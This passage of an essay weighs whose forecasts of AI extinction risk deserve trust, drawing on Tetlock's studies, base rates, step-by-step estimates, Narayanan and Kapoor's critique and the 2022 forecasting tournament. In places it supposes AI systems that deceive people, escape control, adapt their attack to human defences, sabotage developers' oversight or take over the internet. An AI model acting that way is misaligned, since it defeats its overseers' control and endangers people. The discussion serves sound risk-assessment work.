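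One reply is that safety researchers are the specialists whose judgement should count. They study whether trained systems deceive people, seek power or escape control, which is much closer to the disputed question than the machine learning work that made LeCun and Sutton famous. By Collins and Evans's standard, safety researchers are the ones with contributory expertise in that question.

However, many people become safety researchers because they already think the risk is high. Suppose 100 of 1,000 young AI researchers are very worried, and 50 of those 100 go into safety, along with 20 of the other 900. About 71% of the safety researchers will then be very worried, compared with about 5% of the other researchers, before any of them has done any safety research. It would be circular to treat that 71% as the judgement of the best-informed group, since most of its members joined because they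 were already worried. It would be just as circular to exclude them for being worried, and LeCun comes close to doing this when he says that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push".

Self-selection alone doesn't discredit a field. People who become cancer researchers generally think cancer is a serious problem, and people don't usually discount their findings for that reason. But nobody can yet check a safety researcher's estimate of the probability of human extinction the way they can check how many patients die of cancer.

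People who changed their minds are better evidence, because selection into the field cannot explain why they later became more worried. Hinton spent decades developing neural networks before he began to warn about them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing did much to start the field of AI safety, at first expected advanced AI to be friendly, according to the L.A. Times. One reader commenting on Christiano's statement remembers him as the leading advocate of the view that alignment was relatively easy. But these are only three people, and those who became less worried probably attract less attention.

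Safety researchers may also influence one another. Another commenter calls Christiano's outlook the biggest single influence on strategy at Constellation, a centre for AI safety research, although a different reader doubts he is still so influential. If many researchers there took their views from him, their agreement would add little evidence beyond his own opinion.

It would be fairer to choose specialists by their work before asking what they believe, for example by surveying everyone who trains or tests the most capable models. That would include people like Coxon, who worked on training models rather than on safety. His account suggests that even this group would be divided. He says many staff at OpenAI have not fully grasped what is at stake, while staff at Anthropic understand it well. Employees of the two companies do much the same technical work, so differences in technical knowledge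 are unlikely to explain the contrast. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of the debate over AI's dangers, and their company has probably attracted people who shared their concerns.

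## The case for trusting forecasters and outside risk specialists more

If technical knowledge doesn't settle the dispute even among AI specialists, other kinds of experience may deserve more weight. An AI specialist could understand AI better than anyone and still judge the risk of extinction poorly, if they have little practice estimating probabilities from incomplete evidence and little experience of how disasters kill people.

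### Tetlock's study of political experts

The best-known evidence that knowledgeable people can be poor forecasters comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. He collected predictions from 284 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists over about 20 years, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, by Collins, reports that most of them had a doctorate and that they averaged 12 years of experience. The experts gave a probability to each of three possible answers to a question, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election.

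Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner put the total at about 28,000 predictions in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). Begley gives 82,361 in *Why pundits get things wrong*, probably because that figure counts each of the three answers separately.

The average expert did only slightly better than someone who gave every answer a one-in-three chance, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Experts forecasting in their own field struggled to beat experts from other fields. Tetlock and Gardner think that extra knowledge almost stops helping once a person reads a good newspaper attentively. Undergraduates at Berkeley did far worse than the experts, though, so some knowledge did help.

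Doctorates, experience and access to classified information made little difference to experts' accuracy. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) reports that fame did make a difference, and Begley adds that experts who got more media attention were less accurate. Tetlock's explanation is that "hedgehogs", who explain everything with one big idea, make confident, entertaining guests but bad forecasters. "Foxes" draw on many ideas, qualify what they say and make fewer mistakes. This is a reason to distrust lists of famous people's P(doom), including the very low figures on them.

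Extreme pessimists did especially badly. Tetlock writes in *The problem with punditry* that over ten-year periods they gave bleak scenarios a 70% chance on average, but only 12% of them happened. Extreme optimists gave rosy scenarios a 65% chance, and 15% happened. The pessimists' estimates were almost six times too high. Dividing the AI experts' 3% estimate for extinction by the same factor would give about 0.5%, close to the superforecasters' 0.38%. This is only suggestive, because Tetlock's pessimists were not typical experts, and people who overstate the chance of likely-sounding events may not overstate the chance of rare ones by the same factor.

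The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had left out questions that experts would find too easy. The results therefore show that experts are overconfident about disputed questions, not that they are wrong about settled ones. This is a good defence of experts in general, but it gives little support to AI specialists, because extinction from AI is the kind of disputed question that Tetlock asked about.

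### When to trust an expert's intuition

Some experts do have remarkably good intuition. Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), set out to explain why such judgements are reliable in some jobs and not in others. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement and Gary Klein had studied skilled firefighters, so they expected to disagree. They agreed on two conditions:

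1. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with particular outcomes.
2. The person must have had enough practice to learn those cues, with quick and clear feedback.

Nurses meet both conditions. Stock pickers fail the first, because if public information reliably predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it. They may feel as confident as the nurses do, since confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound.

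Extinction from AI has never happened, so nobody can have learned which signs come before it. People who forecast it also get no feedback, except the weak evidence of each year in which it doesn't happen.

AI researchers do get fast feedback in their daily work, because they soon see whether a change in training improves a model. Kahneman and Klein warn that professionals are often skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, and that neither they nor outsiders can easily tell where the skill ends. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking unpaid bills but much worse at spotting fraud. A researcher who is usually right about training could feel equally sure about extinction without good reason.

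However, the two conditions concern intuition. An explicit argument, such as Christiano's about what training rewards, can be sound even if its author has never had feedback on a similar forecast. Superforecasters don't meet the conditions either when they forecast extinction, so Kahneman and Klein's work is a reason to distrust everyone's intuitions about it, including a superforecaster's sense that 3% sounds too high.

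When cues are weak, Kahneman and Klein recommend simple statistical rules, which people can apply consistently. They cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which such rules beat professionals in 63, did worse in eight and did about equally well in the rest. But these rules have to be based on similar past cases, and there are none for human extinction from AI.

Later evidence suggests that Kahneman and Klein went too far when they wrote that long-term political forecasting is close to impossible. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists in nuclear proliferation were better than other forecasters at predicting which countries would declare nuclear weapons, but specialists in border disputes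 were no better at predicting which borders would change.

The proliferation specialists' lead over the generalists was larger for forecasts over 25 years than over five, according to figures in Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*. Given one country that went nuclear within five years and one that didn't, the specialists gave the higher probability to the right country about 98% of the time, compared with 93% for the generalists. Over 25 years the figures were 97% and 89%. The specialists also overestimated the danger less than the generalists did, although Tetlock and his colleagues had expected them to exaggerate it because they studied it. That counts against assuming that AI specialists exaggerate just because AI is their subject.

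This is the best evidence in these studies for trusting specialists about the distant future, but it comes from only 15 proliferation specialists. Nuclear proliferation is also unusually regular, because it depends on a country having the technology to build a bomb and leaders who think it worth building, whereas borders change for many different reasons. The specialists could also learn from the several countries that had built nuclear weapons by 1988, while AI specialists have no past case of human extinction to study.

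### Reasoning from base rates

A careful forecaster starts from the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before, and then adjusts for how the present case differs. According to Astral Codex Ten, both experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament mostly did this when they predicted how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency, and their answers were similar.

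For an event that has never happened, the simplest base rate is zero, but zero is too low because a first time is always possible. A standard correction is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened in *k* out of *n* past trials, the rule gives it this probability in the next one:

(*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

The rule assumes that, before seeing any data, every possible rate was equally likely. Our species has survived for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. With *k* = 0 and *n* = 3,000, the rule gives a probability of extinction in the next century of 1 in 3,002, or about 0.03%. Superforecasters gave extinction from AI alone more than ten times that probability, so they thought this century was more dangerous than an average one.

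Another argument is based on the history of predictions about technology. Peter McCluskey, the unusually worried superforecaster mentioned earlier, said some sceptics in the tournament remembered that the internet had affected economic growth less than people predicted. He also understood why anyone who followed AI through the news would see 75 years of hype, with the breakthrough always about 30 years away. If most predictions that a technology would have enormous effects have been wrong, a prediction that AI will kill everyone starts with a low probability.

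But the answer depends on what a person counts as a similar event, so the same rule gives very different results for three comparison classes. The ten feared technologies are an assumption for this example.

| Comparison class | Past cases | Ended in extinction | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries of human existence | 3,000 | 0 | 0.03% |
| New technologies that people feared would end the world | 10 | 0 | 8% |
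| Human species that met a more capable one (Neanderthals and Denisovans) | 2 | 2 | 75% |

The highest estimate is more than 2,000 times the lowest, a much larger gap than the eightfold one between the AI experts and the superforecasters. None of the three classes is clearly right. Most of the 3,000 centuries had no technology that could kill everyone, ten technologies are too few to rule out a risk of several per cent, and researchers still dispute why the Neanderthals disappeared. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention the view that every event is unique in some way, so a forecaster always has to choose a class.

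Choosing a good base rate takes knowledge of the subject. In 1988 Tetlock asked about 21 countries that were candidates for nuclear weapons, and three, or 14%, had declared such weapons by 2022. If he had asked about all of the roughly 200 countries in the world, the rate would have been about 1.5%. He narrowed the list by looking for past or present weapons programmes and for the technical capacity to start one. A sensible base rate for AI depends on whether AI is more like the internet or more like a rival species. That depends partly on how capable AI will become, which AI specialists know most about.

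Another objection is that survivors can't observe their own extinction. Imagine 1,000 civilisations that each have a 50% chance of dying out every century. After five centuries about 31 are left, and none of them has an extinction in its history. If they used Laplace's rule, they would estimate the risk in the next century at one in seven, when it is really one in two. Humanity's record of survival could be misleading in the same way.

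The objection applies much less to other evidence. Fossils show that a typical mammal species lasts very roughly a million years, which implies a natural extinction risk of about 0.01% a century, and survivors can observe disasters that kill a tenth of the population. The natural risk is therefore probably low. The objection hardly matters for AI, because a record made almost entirely before computers existed is weak evidence about its risks.

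### Four steps to extinction

A forecaster can estimate the risk without a comparison class by splitting extinction into steps, estimating the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying the probabilities. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Step | Who knows most about it | Worried person | Sceptical person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds sufficiently capable AI by 2100 | AI researchers, economists | 80% | 48% |
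| The AI or its users try to kill on a vast scale | AI safety researchers, terrorism and security specialists | 30% | 18% |
| Defences fail | Epidemiologists, military and cybersecurity specialists | 50% | 30% |
| No one survives | Specialists in disease, famine and disasters | 25% | 15% |
| **Extinction from AI** | **No single field** | **3%** | **0.39%** |

The final estimates differ almost eightfold, about as much as those of the AI experts and the superforecasters in 2022, but the two people differ by a factor of no more than about 1.7 on any step. If one of them thought defences had a 50% chance of failing and the other thought 30%, few people would call it a deep disagreement. Four differences of that size in the same direction multiply to produce the almost eightfold gap.

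The table also gives a good reason to listen to outside specialists, who know most about two of the steps and part of a third. Suppose the worried person is an AI researcher who accepts the sceptic's numbers for defences and survival, perhaps after reading analyses like RAND's. Their estimate would fall from 3% to about 1.1% without any change in their views about AI.

The real disagreement is probably spread less evenly across the steps. In a later study of people chosen because they disagreed, the sceptics put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at 90% and the worried group put it at 88%, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris. If people agree on that first step, an eightfold gap in overall risk requires them to differ by a factor of two on each of the other three. The two groups in that study differed 250-fold on the overall risk, which would require a factor of more than six on each of those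 three steps, so mild disagreements can't explain every dispute.

Most of the gap in the tournament probably comes from the steps before the last. The medians imply that the AI experts thought extinction was only about 1.4 times as likely to follow an AI catastrophe as the superforecasters did. Astral Codex Ten suggests that many forecasters expected human-level AI but doubted that it would lead to superintelligence. If so, the groups may have agreed about when AI would match people but disagreed about whether such AI would be "sufficiently capable".

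The steps also depend on one another. Defences that would stop a terrorist with a chatbot might be useless against an AI that could outthink every government, so an epidemiologist can't estimate the third step without knowing what kind of AI to assume. If AI specialists assume a far more capable system than the epidemiologist does, multiplying their estimates will give too low a result.

Splitting a question into parts can also distort the answer. Someone who lists eight necessary steps and cautiously gives each an 80% chance ends up with 17%, even if several of the steps are almost certain. Listing many possible routes to an outcome can push the estimate up instead. Tetlock asked some of his experts whether Canada would break up, then split the possibilities into detailed scenarios involving elections, referendums and recessions. Collins reports that the probabilities, which should have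 added up to 100%, came to 158% on average and 209% among the foxes. Sceptics who list everything that must go wrong may therefore underestimate the risk, while people who spend years imagining ways AI could kill everyone may overestimate it.

### Whether forecasting skill carries over

Superforecasters' advantage over experts is smaller than people often think, even on the short-range political questions that made their reputation. Many people have repeated the claim that the best amateurs beat US intelligence analysts by 30%. Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) traced it to an unpublished study that had used a better method to combine the amateurs' forecasts than the analysts'. In a fair comparison the amateurs led by 10%, which could have been chance. Good Judgment, which developed the superforecasting approach, says it has no data on whether any individual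 superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

ForecastBench, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, also measures superforecasters' skill. Always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Superforecasters score 68.9 and ordinary people 62.8, according to *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026). The best specialised AI systems now score 68.8, although they answered different questions and the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. Superforecasters are clearly better than ordinary people, but even on short-range questions they score closer to guessing than to perfect foresight.

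Practice on short-term questions could also make people underestimate long-term risk. Tetlock and colleagues note that a risk of 1% a year adds up to 63% over a century, yet some people still estimate 1% for the whole century. The superforecasters did not obviously make this mistake. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was nearly 4,000 times higher for 2100 than for 2030, though the period was only about ten times as long.

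Extinction from AI depends on a new technology, and superforecasters have underestimated how fast it would improve. General forecasting skill can't fully make up for that. The Institute for Progress reports that in a project tracking forecasts on 217 infectious-disease questions, experienced forecasters were only 3% better than the average expert, and experts with forecasting experience did best. For extinction from AI, that suggests looking for people who know AI or disasters well and also have a forecasting record, rather than superforecasters in general.

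Outside risk specialists can carry their skill over more easily, because they would be judging the things they already study. An epidemiologist who has worked through several outbreaks has seen which defences fail and how quickly, and that knowledge would matter whether a person or an AI had released the disease. But a hostile AI, unlike a natural disease, could study the response and change its plans.

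## The case for relying on no group's probability

AI specialists, outside risk specialists and superforecasters all have some relevant skill, but nobody has been able to check a forecast of human extinction. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor therefore advise governments not to base policy on any group's figures (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, 2024). They republished the essay in autumn 2026, when P(doom) was widely covered in the news, and wrote that the latest estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024.

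### What gives a probability its authority

If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, any sensible person would ask for their evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think people forget to do this with AI forecasts because most probabilities they see, such as those behind insurance premiums, come from a sound method, so a guess written as a percentage looks as if it does too.

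Governments need better evidence than private individuals do. Someone who bets on a horse because of a tip risks only their own money, but a government that acts on a forecast makes other people bear the consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stopped companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, the people who lost out could fairly ask for reasons they could examine themselves, and an expert's unexplained 3% estimate of extinction risk would not be enough.

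Forecasters can justify a probability in three main ways, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each fails for extinction from AI.

A car insurer can estimate a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have had accidents. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers are chosen, which is good enough for setting premiums. Political events are harder, but Tetlock has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent, would have belonged to broader classes such as failed negotiations. For AI, people have suggested using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as past cases. None of these includes anyone building a superintelligent AI or losing control of one, which are the main things forecasters are unsure about. With Laplace's rule, the choice of past cases can move the estimate from 0.03% to 75%.

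Scientists can estimate the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, even though none ever has, because they have a tested causal model. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from these to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how big an impact would raise enough dust to destroy agriculture worldwide. No comparable model exists for extinction from AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computation human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far less reliable than the asteroid calculations, and the estimate wouldn't help anyone judge whether people could control such an AI.

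Without past cases or a model, forecasters can only ask others to trust their judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the reasons participants gave were much the same speculation as in everyday conversations about superintelligence. One idea was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

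### Why a good record may not be enough

A strong record can justify trust even when a forecaster can't explain a particular answer, but only on questions that need the same skill. Few people would believe someone who had predicted many elections correctly and then announced that aliens would land within a year. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, lists as an open problem how quickly AI forecasters' skill declines as questions become less familiar.

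Rare events cause a further problem. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, with these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always states the true probability. The second does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk 10,000 times over. Their scores would be almost the same:

1. Under the squared penalty described earlier, a floor of *ε* costs the second forecaster an average of *ε*³ ÷ 3 per forecast. With *ε* = 0.01, that is about 0.0000003.
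2. Luck moves the score on a single forecast by about 0.3, roughly a million times as much.
3. The effect of luck on an average shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so the difference would show up reliably only after about a trillion of them.

With the logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more harshly, it would still take about a hundred million.

These huge numbers come from mixing rare events with ordinary ones. Testing only the forecasts of 1% would take far fewer events. If 300 independent events each had a 1% chance of happening, the probability that none would happen is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A forecaster who gave 1% to 300 one-in-a-million events would therefore soon look too pessimistic, so Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to call such overestimates "empirically undetectable". But the test would need 300 suitable events, or about 30,000 for forecasts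 of 0.01%, and a habit of exaggerating other rare risks might not carry over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that paying people to predict one another's forecasts, as the tournament did, has worked elsewhere, for example in forecasting the effects of Covid-19 policies. The method works only if forecasters get closer to the truth when they try harder and have no easier way to guess what others will say. Now that the tournament's medians are public, participants in a new tournament could start from those, and their answers might converge without any new evidence.

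Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinite penalty if it happens, so unsure forecasters have a reason to choose a figure near the top of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor are more precise in a note, where they say the rule rewards forecasters for reporting the mean of their range. That is hardly a bias, because someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2% should give a probability of about 1%, which is also the right figure for calculating expected deaths.

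### Why waiting does not help

Tetlock's solution to vague predictions was to define the event precisely, set a deadline and wait. The economics writer Tim Harford points out in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) that this doesn't work well for testing a prediction that everyone will die.

Waiting tells people very little even about a disaster that leaves survivors. In LEAP's 2026 survey, the median expert gave an AI catastrophe a 0.3% chance by the end of 2030, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.1%. If the world reaches 2031 without one, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the lower forecast was the better one by:

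P(no catastrophe, if the chance was 0.1%) ÷ P(no catastrophe, if the chance was 0.3%) = 0.999 ÷ 0.997 ≈ 1.002

Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right would now favour the superforecasters' by 50.05% to 49.95%. If the same two probabilities applied to every later period of the same length, doubling the odds would take about 350 periods without a catastrophe, or more than 1,500 years. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence, but it would favour the experts' forecast by only three to one.

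Waiting is a much better test of very high forecasts than of low ones. If one person gives a catastrophe a 70% chance by 2030 and another gives it 0.3%, then no catastrophe by that date is 3.3 times as likely under the second forecast as under the first. Some of the most alarming predictions of 2026 will therefore be easier to judge within a few years, but the dispute between the typical expert and the typical superforecaster will not.

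### Forecasting smaller harms

Harford sees more promise in forecasts of smaller losses. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes one source of these, the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which combines the forecasts of four leading AI models and covers harms of many sizes, up to the death of a tenth of humanity. At its launch in September 2026, its combined forecast was a 0.47% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and a 6% chance by 2050, though the individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Nobody can check the 6% for decades, but people will find out much sooner how well the same models predict smaller losses, and Harford thinks we might learn something about larger losses from that.

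Researchers use the frequency of small asteroid impacts to estimate the frequency of large ones. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, doubts that they could do the same with AI accidents, because AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. Even a good trend would describe present systems, and the people most worried about extinction are worried about future ones.

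Another difficulty is that a deadly AI accident wouldn't show that the more worried group had been right, though it would make many people more afraid of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP forecasts imply that experts see about a 31% chance, and superforecasters about 35%, of AI causing an event by 2035 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. If such an event happens by then, it will favour the superforecasters' forecast by a factor of about 1.13, even though they are less worried about catastrophe than the experts.

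Harford also doubts that an accurate number would be enough. He describes planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about what kind of machine would supply it. They could have forecast demand perfectly and still not foreseen laptops and game consoles. Similarly, knowing that the chance of an AI catastrophe was 2% wouldn't help a government decide whether to protect laboratories, power grids or the AI companies' own computers.

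A forecast also depends on what forecasters expect people to do about the danger. If everyone were sure that engineers would deflect any dangerous asteroid, the forecast of extinction from asteroids would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be a mistake. A reader's comment on Hanania's essay suggests that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to restrict AI. Using their forecasts to argue against restrictions would undermine the reason the forecasts were low.

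Narayanan advises the forecasting project LEAP and considers it extremely valuable, but thinks that useful quantitative models are out of reach for existential risk from AI in particular. Forecasts about AI's abilities and economic effects can be checked within a few years, so forecasters can build a track record on them. The questions still need careful wording. For example, the combined forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of human–machine intelligence parity by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that figure, but thought it meant little for policy because the question defined parity by results in graduate exams.

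LEAP's question about AI catastrophe is harder to fit into this distinction. It isn't about extinction, but forecasters still have no past cases or tested model to base a forecast on. Narayanan can value the panel's other forecasts and give this one little weight without contradicting himself.

### In defence of using numbers

If nobody can show that the risk is 10%, nobody can show that it is 0.001% either. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asks how they can then be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, since that is also a forecast. They answer part of this by arguing that those who want to limit other people's freedom must justify their estimates. This is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. It also overlooks people whom AI companies put in danger without their consent.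 The philosopher Carissa Véliz, in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), complains that those who carry most of the risk don't make the decisions.

Governments also can't avoid weighing the danger, because doing nothing is a decision too. Suppose a safety rule would halve the chance of a disaster that kills 800 million people, but would delay new medicines and so cost 10,000 lives. Judged by expected deaths, the rule is worth having if the chance of the disaster, *p*, satisfies:

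*p* × ½ × 800,000,000 > 10,000

This is true whenever *p* is above 0.0025%. A government that rejected the rule on these grounds would be acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if it never named a figure. LEAP's experts and superforecasters both gave much higher probabilities, even for 2030, so the government wouldn't need to decide which group to believe. If the rule led to a million deaths instead, *p* would have to be above 0.25% to justify it. The rule would then be narrowly justified on the experts' 0.3% but not on the superforecasters' 0.1%.

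Rough estimates are therefore often good enough for deciding on cheap precautions, but decisions about expensive ones can depend on differences between estimates that nobody knows how to settle. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, adds that even a one-in-a-thousand chance is far from reassuring, because people regularly take great care to avoid dangers that are much less likely and harmful.

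In calculations like this, some people count the loss of everyone who might ever be born, which makes extinction so bad that almost any probability above zero would justify almost any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal hell is reason enough to believe in God. If the conclusion would be the same at 10% and at 0.00001%, it doesn't depend on the estimate.

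Giving probabilities can also help people notice disagreements they would miss if they used only words. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, cited a P(doom) of 15% as a sign of techno-optimism, which bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as evidence that numbers communicate badly, because people interpret them so differently. But if Khan had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have known that she meant a 15% chance of doom. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves use a number to explain their objection, saying that Khan's figure was about a thousand times too high to count as optimism.

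Finally, people who disagree about extinction can look for earlier events that they also disagree about. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how sceptics and worried experts tried to find such cruxes, usually ones that would be settled by 2030. Suppose one theory gives a 60% chance that AI agents will sabotage their developers' oversight in ordinary commercial use by then, and a rival theory gives 10%. If it happens, the odds shift sixfold towards the first theory. If it doesn't, they shift by a factor of 2.25 towards the second. Either result would shift the odds far more than surviving until 2031, which shifts them by a factor of only 1.002. However, a sceptic could accept that AI agents sabotage oversight and still doubt that this would lead to extinction.

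### Imprecise, uninformative or safe to ignore

Critics of P(doom) may mean that the numbers are imprecise, that they are uninformative, or that governments can ignore the risk. Their arguments strongly support the first claim, partly support the second and don't support the third.

Forecasters who have spent months on the question still differ a hundredfold, so it is hard to deny that their probabilities are imprecise. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that a single probability also hides how much the forecaster doesn't know. For example, if only three sides of a six-sided die are visible, one with a star and two blank, those sides suggest a one in three chance of rolling a star. But the hidden sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the true chance could be as low as one in six or as high as two in three.

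Lohn suggests asking experts how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), how certain they are that it won't (*N*), and how much they simply don't know. The three answers must add up to 100%, and the implied probability is:

*C* ÷ (*C* + *N*)

An expert can split 100% between catastrophe, no catastrophe and "don't know". One who answers 25%, 75% and 0% gives a catastrophe a 25% probability. One who answers 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6% gives it the same probability once the "don't know" share is set aside, but admits to almost complete ignorance. Lohn thinks that so much ignorance could justify stronger action, because it means there is little evidence against a catastrophe.

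The extra questions would probably make disagreements clearer, but the answers would still be guesses, and the results would depend heavily on how analysts interpret those answers. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. Their combined confidence is 32% if analysts treat the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance, but only 3% or 4% if analysts treat the remainder as confidence that a catastrophe won't happen.

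A stronger claim is that the numbers are uninformative. Narayanan and Kapoor think they mostly reflect how much different groups "fret about AI", and Véliz writes that predictions vary widely because "we are clueless". But wide disagreement doesn't prove that every estimate is worthless, because some forecasters may have better reasons than others. Véliz also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, and Narayanan and Kapoor would give the superforecasters' estimates more weight than the AI experts' if they had to use any. All three would have no reason to prefer one group's estimates if the numbers contained no information.

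The case is much stronger for a narrower claim, that the estimates can't show whether the risk of extinction by 2100 is nearer 0.4% or 3%, and shouldn't be a government's only reason for an expensive restriction. The estimates still show what each group believes and which assumptions change its answer. LEAP's experts, for example, thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely if AI progress was rapid as if it was slow. Even if both probabilities are badly wrong, a government can learn from them that the experts' worry depends on the speed of AI progress.

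These arguments don't make the risk safe to ignore, and the critics don't say they do. The writers in Breakthrough Journal dismiss P(doom) but think governments must prepare for people using AI to do terrible damage. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help across a wide range of risk levels, including negligible ones. In their follow-up essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they agree with AI safety advocates that society spends far too little on protection against catastrophes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claims that swarms of AI agents could take over the whole internet, and Narayanan and Kapoor think even that claim deserves study.

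Their main example is pandemics, where forecasters had much better evidence than they do for AI. A 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost only $1–2 per person a year in most countries. Governments didn't pay for it before Covid-19 and have since funded only a fraction of what is needed.

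## Whether past accuracy shows whom to believe

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to use it, but participants in the 2022 tournament also answered questions about the next few years. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Those 38 concerned AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. A clear winner on these questions would give laypeople some of the track-record evidence that Goldman thought might be the most useful.

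### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the difference between the 50th and the 57th person in a ranking of 100. This difference could easily be due to chance.

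Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters were further off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
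| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

By Bayes' rule, each result shifts the odds towards the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of two to four. If the four results were independent, together they would shift the odds by a factor of about 65. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

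The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

On all of these questions, the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did. That made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Perhaps AI specialists understood their field better than outsiders, or perhaps specialists tend to be optimistic about new technology and AI happened to be the field where optimism was right. Two climate questions are too few to show which explanation is correct.

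Most individual forecasters in each group also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing will change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. They would not help with forecasting extinction, because a rule that predicts no change gives it a probability of zero.

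Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing the best group did. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. That advantage was over five times the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups. Some kind of expertise did matter, since educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would place them about third from last among 100 participants.

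### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and compared the groups' risk estimates for 2100. The more accurate participants were neither consistently more nor consistently less worried than the others. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

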